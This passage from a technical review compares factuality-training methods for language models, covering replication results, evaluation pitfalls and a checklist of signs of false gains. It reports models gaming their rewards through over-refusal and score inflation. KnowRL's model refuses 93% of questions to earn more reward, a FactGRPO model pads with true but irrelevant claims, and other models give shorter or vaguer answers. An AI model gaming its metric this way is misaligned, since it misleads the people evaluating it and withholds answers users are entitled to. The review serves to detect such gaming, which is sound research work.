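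Amatya and colleagues then retrained Gemma-2B with the method but without the general preference data. After three rounds, F1@100 had fallen 2.64 points, from 42.8 to 40.1. This is consistent with Huang and Chen's own test without that data, so the gain depends on the data mixture and not on the sentence loss alone.

The other four methods also fell short of their published results in some respect. A new 70-billion-parameter FLAME model beat standard training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. A judge preferred its answers over the standard model's in 37.7% of comparisons, down from the published 51.2%, which does not support the claim that factuality training doesn't reduce helpfulness. FAITH's reinforcement learning stage added 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 in the matching published test. The FactGRPO run used about a tenth of the original training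 steps and achieved roughly a tenth of the published gain in precision. KnowRL's published gain reappeared, but only because the model refused most questions.

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and scored long answers with VERISCORE. The table shows the results for 490 biographies. The last column excludes claims that a language model judged not to address the prompt.

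| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FactAlign made almost no difference to the biographies. On 248 fact-seeking instructions, its precision was 59.8%, against 61.8% for the untrained model, and its recall was significantly lower (65.1% against 68.1%). It also didn't significantly improve results on two sets of short questions. Across all methods and tests, Amatya and colleagues found only two significant improvements. One was in FAITH's filtered precision, which comes from answers of a few words. The other was a 1.7-point gain in FactGRPO's filtered F1 on biographies.

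These results are weaker evidence against sentence-level training than they may seem. Amatya and colleagues used small adapters and mostly smaller budgets, and they trained each method only once. In the four methods that begin with a supervised stage, the later preference or reinforcement learning stage changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. The methods may do little, or the training may have been too light for them to work. FLAME's supervised data also contained answers from a different model, Llama-2-70B, although the method depends on a model learning from its own answers.

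The study also does not test credit assignment directly. It does not run FactAlign without the sentence loss, and it does not include Mask-DPO among its five methods. Its results therefore cast doubt on complete training recipes but do not show whether sentence labels work better than response labels within a recipe.

### Irrelevant claims, evidence and judges

The evaluation often affected the scores more than training did. VERISCORE gives credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1, and the relevance part was zero. FactGRPO calculates the factuality part as $S/(1+C)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $C$ is the total number of claims,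 so 13 claims, all supported, would earn that score. Adding a reward for relevance made no measurable difference, probably because it was worth at most 0.1.

Such claims appeared in roughly two-fifths of the biographies from every model that wrote at length, including the untrained one, so training is not their only source. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the fact-seeking instructions. These drops are upper limits, because the human audit confirmed only 55% of the claims that the filter marked as irrelevant. The filter also removed FactAlign's small deficit on biographies, so differences of this size depend on what counts as an answer to the question.

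Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search had a larger effect, lowering precision by about 20 points. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead became significant. A trainer using only one source would have reached a different conclusion about FactGRPO depending on which source they chose. Reporting results from both would show which gains depend on the source.

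For short questions, measured gains depend heavily on the model that grades the answers. Amatya and colleagues regraded the TruthfulQA answers with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of GPT-4o. Regrading changed up to a third of the labels for a method and reduced FactAlign's lead over the untrained model from 1.9 points to 0.3. Large differences remained, with FactGRPO and FAITH scoring far below the untrained model under both judges.

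The choice of K in F1@K can change whether a result is significant. Amatya and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in an earlier pool of answers, which was 20 for biographies. After they added another model to the pool, the median rose to 23, and at that value FactGRPO's one significant gain was no longer significant. The choice mattered less for FactAlign, which scored about 1.5 points below the untrained model on biographies at each of five values from 5 to 29. Fixing K before training and reporting results at a few other values would prevent researchers from creating a gain by choosing a convenient K.

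### A stronger response-level baseline

A finer-grained method should also beat the best simple alternative, which may no longer be ordinary DPO. The January 2026 paper on factuality-aware preference learning introduced F-DPO, which needs only one label per answer, either factual or hallucinated. It starts from about 80,000 general preference pairs, in which the preferred answer is sometimes less accurate. GPT-4o-mini labels the answers, and a language model creates extra false answers by adding errors to correct ones. If a pair's preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, F-DPO swaps them.

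The final training set has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, only the chosen answer is factual. For these pairs the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\lambda\right]\right),$$

with $\lambda=100$ in the main experiments. In the other 25,000 pairs, both answers have the same label and the loss is ordinary DPO. With $\lambda=100$, the push on a pair stays near its maximum until the gap between the two log-ratios approaches 100. For the original pair of Curie biographies, where the gap was 2.6, the factor at $\beta=0.1$ would be almost exactly 0.1 instead of 0.0435. F-DPO therefore trains harder on pairs with a clear difference in accuracy.

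For Qwen3-8B, the margin contributed more than the swapping:

| Training | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| DPO with swapped pairs | 28.0% |
| F-DPO without swapping | 15.0% |
| F-DPO | 8.4% |

The fall from 42.4% to 8.4% is not comparable with Mask-DPO's results because the scoring, models and prompts were all different. In the first case, an answer counts as hallucinated if GPT-4o-mini rates its factuality below 5 out of 10, so a long answer with one wrong date could easily pass. ANAH-v2, which scored Mask-DPO, checks every sentence against a reference document.

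F-DPO's figures are also weaker because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. It seems to have judged more than factual accuracy. In one printed example, it gave a refusal to help break an agency's encryption 9 out of 10 for factuality, and gave an answer that went along with the request 1 out of 10. A model could therefore improve its score by refusing more harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from outside the training data, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or about ten more answers out of 805.

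Some independent evidence supports F-DPO. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which can be scored without a judge, F-DPO raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The paper's experiments do not include a model trained with Mask-DPO, so they cannot show which of the two methods is better.

A trainer who already has sentence labels could run the F-DPO baseline without further annotation. Pairs ranked by factual precision never need swapping, so F-DPO would differ from ordinary DPO only in its larger margin. The trainer would have to choose a cut-off for counting an answer as factual, such as 80% of sentences correct. If the cut-off allowed no errors, few chosen answers would pass, and F-DPO would reduce to ordinary DPO on most pairs. If training with sentence labels does not beat this baseline, the trainer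 could get the same result more simply by giving clear-cut pairs more influence.

### Symptoms of a false gain

Several changes in a model's answers can raise its factuality score without making the model more accurate, and each of these changes can be measured.

| Symptom | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Shorter answers | Supported and unsupported claims per answer, and F1@K at several values of K |
| Vague sentences | Claims per 100 words, and how many of the original answer's supported claims remain |
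| Repetition | Supported claims after removing near-duplicates, and the share of answers that repeat a sentence |
| True but irrelevant claims | Precision and claim counts after a relevance filter |
| Refusals | The refusal rate, and correct answers as a share of all questions |

FAITH is the extreme case of short answers. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3, and it had the highest precision in the table above. On the fact-seeking instructions, its precision was 10.1%, because most of its answers contained no claims and VERISCORE scored those as zero. Excluding them raised its precision to 78.1%. Precision scores should therefore be reported with the rule used for answers that contain no claims.

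Word counts alone can mislead, because a shorter answer can contain more claims. When Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma with FactAlign, answers fell from 705 to 593 words, but claims rose from 7.7 to 10.0 per 100 words, so the total rose slightly. Unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones, and the score fell.

Vagueness is harder to detect, because a vague sentence may still count as true. In the printed example about the hei-tiki, the Llama model before Mask-DPO wrote that the pendant is carved from greenstone and that women traditionally wore it, both of which the reference document supports. After Mask-DPO, its answer mentions neither and says that the object's exact purpose "is not well-documented". A trainer could detect such losses across a test set by checking whether each supported claim in the original model's answers still appears after training. Claims also disappear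 through random variation between samples, so the trainer should compare the loss with that found in a second sample from the original model.

Repetition can inflate claim counts without adding information. In one FactAlign biography, VERISCORE counted "a community leader" and the ungrammatical "an community leader" as two supported claims. Checking the untrained model for repetition is just as important, because the problem may predate training. A third of the original Gemma model's answers repeated a sentence at least three times. Retraining reduced the share to 19%, but the factuality score did not reflect this improvement in the writing.

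Refusals can raise a model's accuracy score even when it answers fewer questions correctly. In a test of KnowRL's released model on 500 short factual questions, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward, which is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, helps explain this behaviour. If the chance of being right is $p$, trying to answer earns $3p-1$ on average, so refusing earns more whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. Some refusals are useful, since a model that does not know an answer should say so. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately lets readers judge whether the drop in wrong answers was worth the loss of correct ones.
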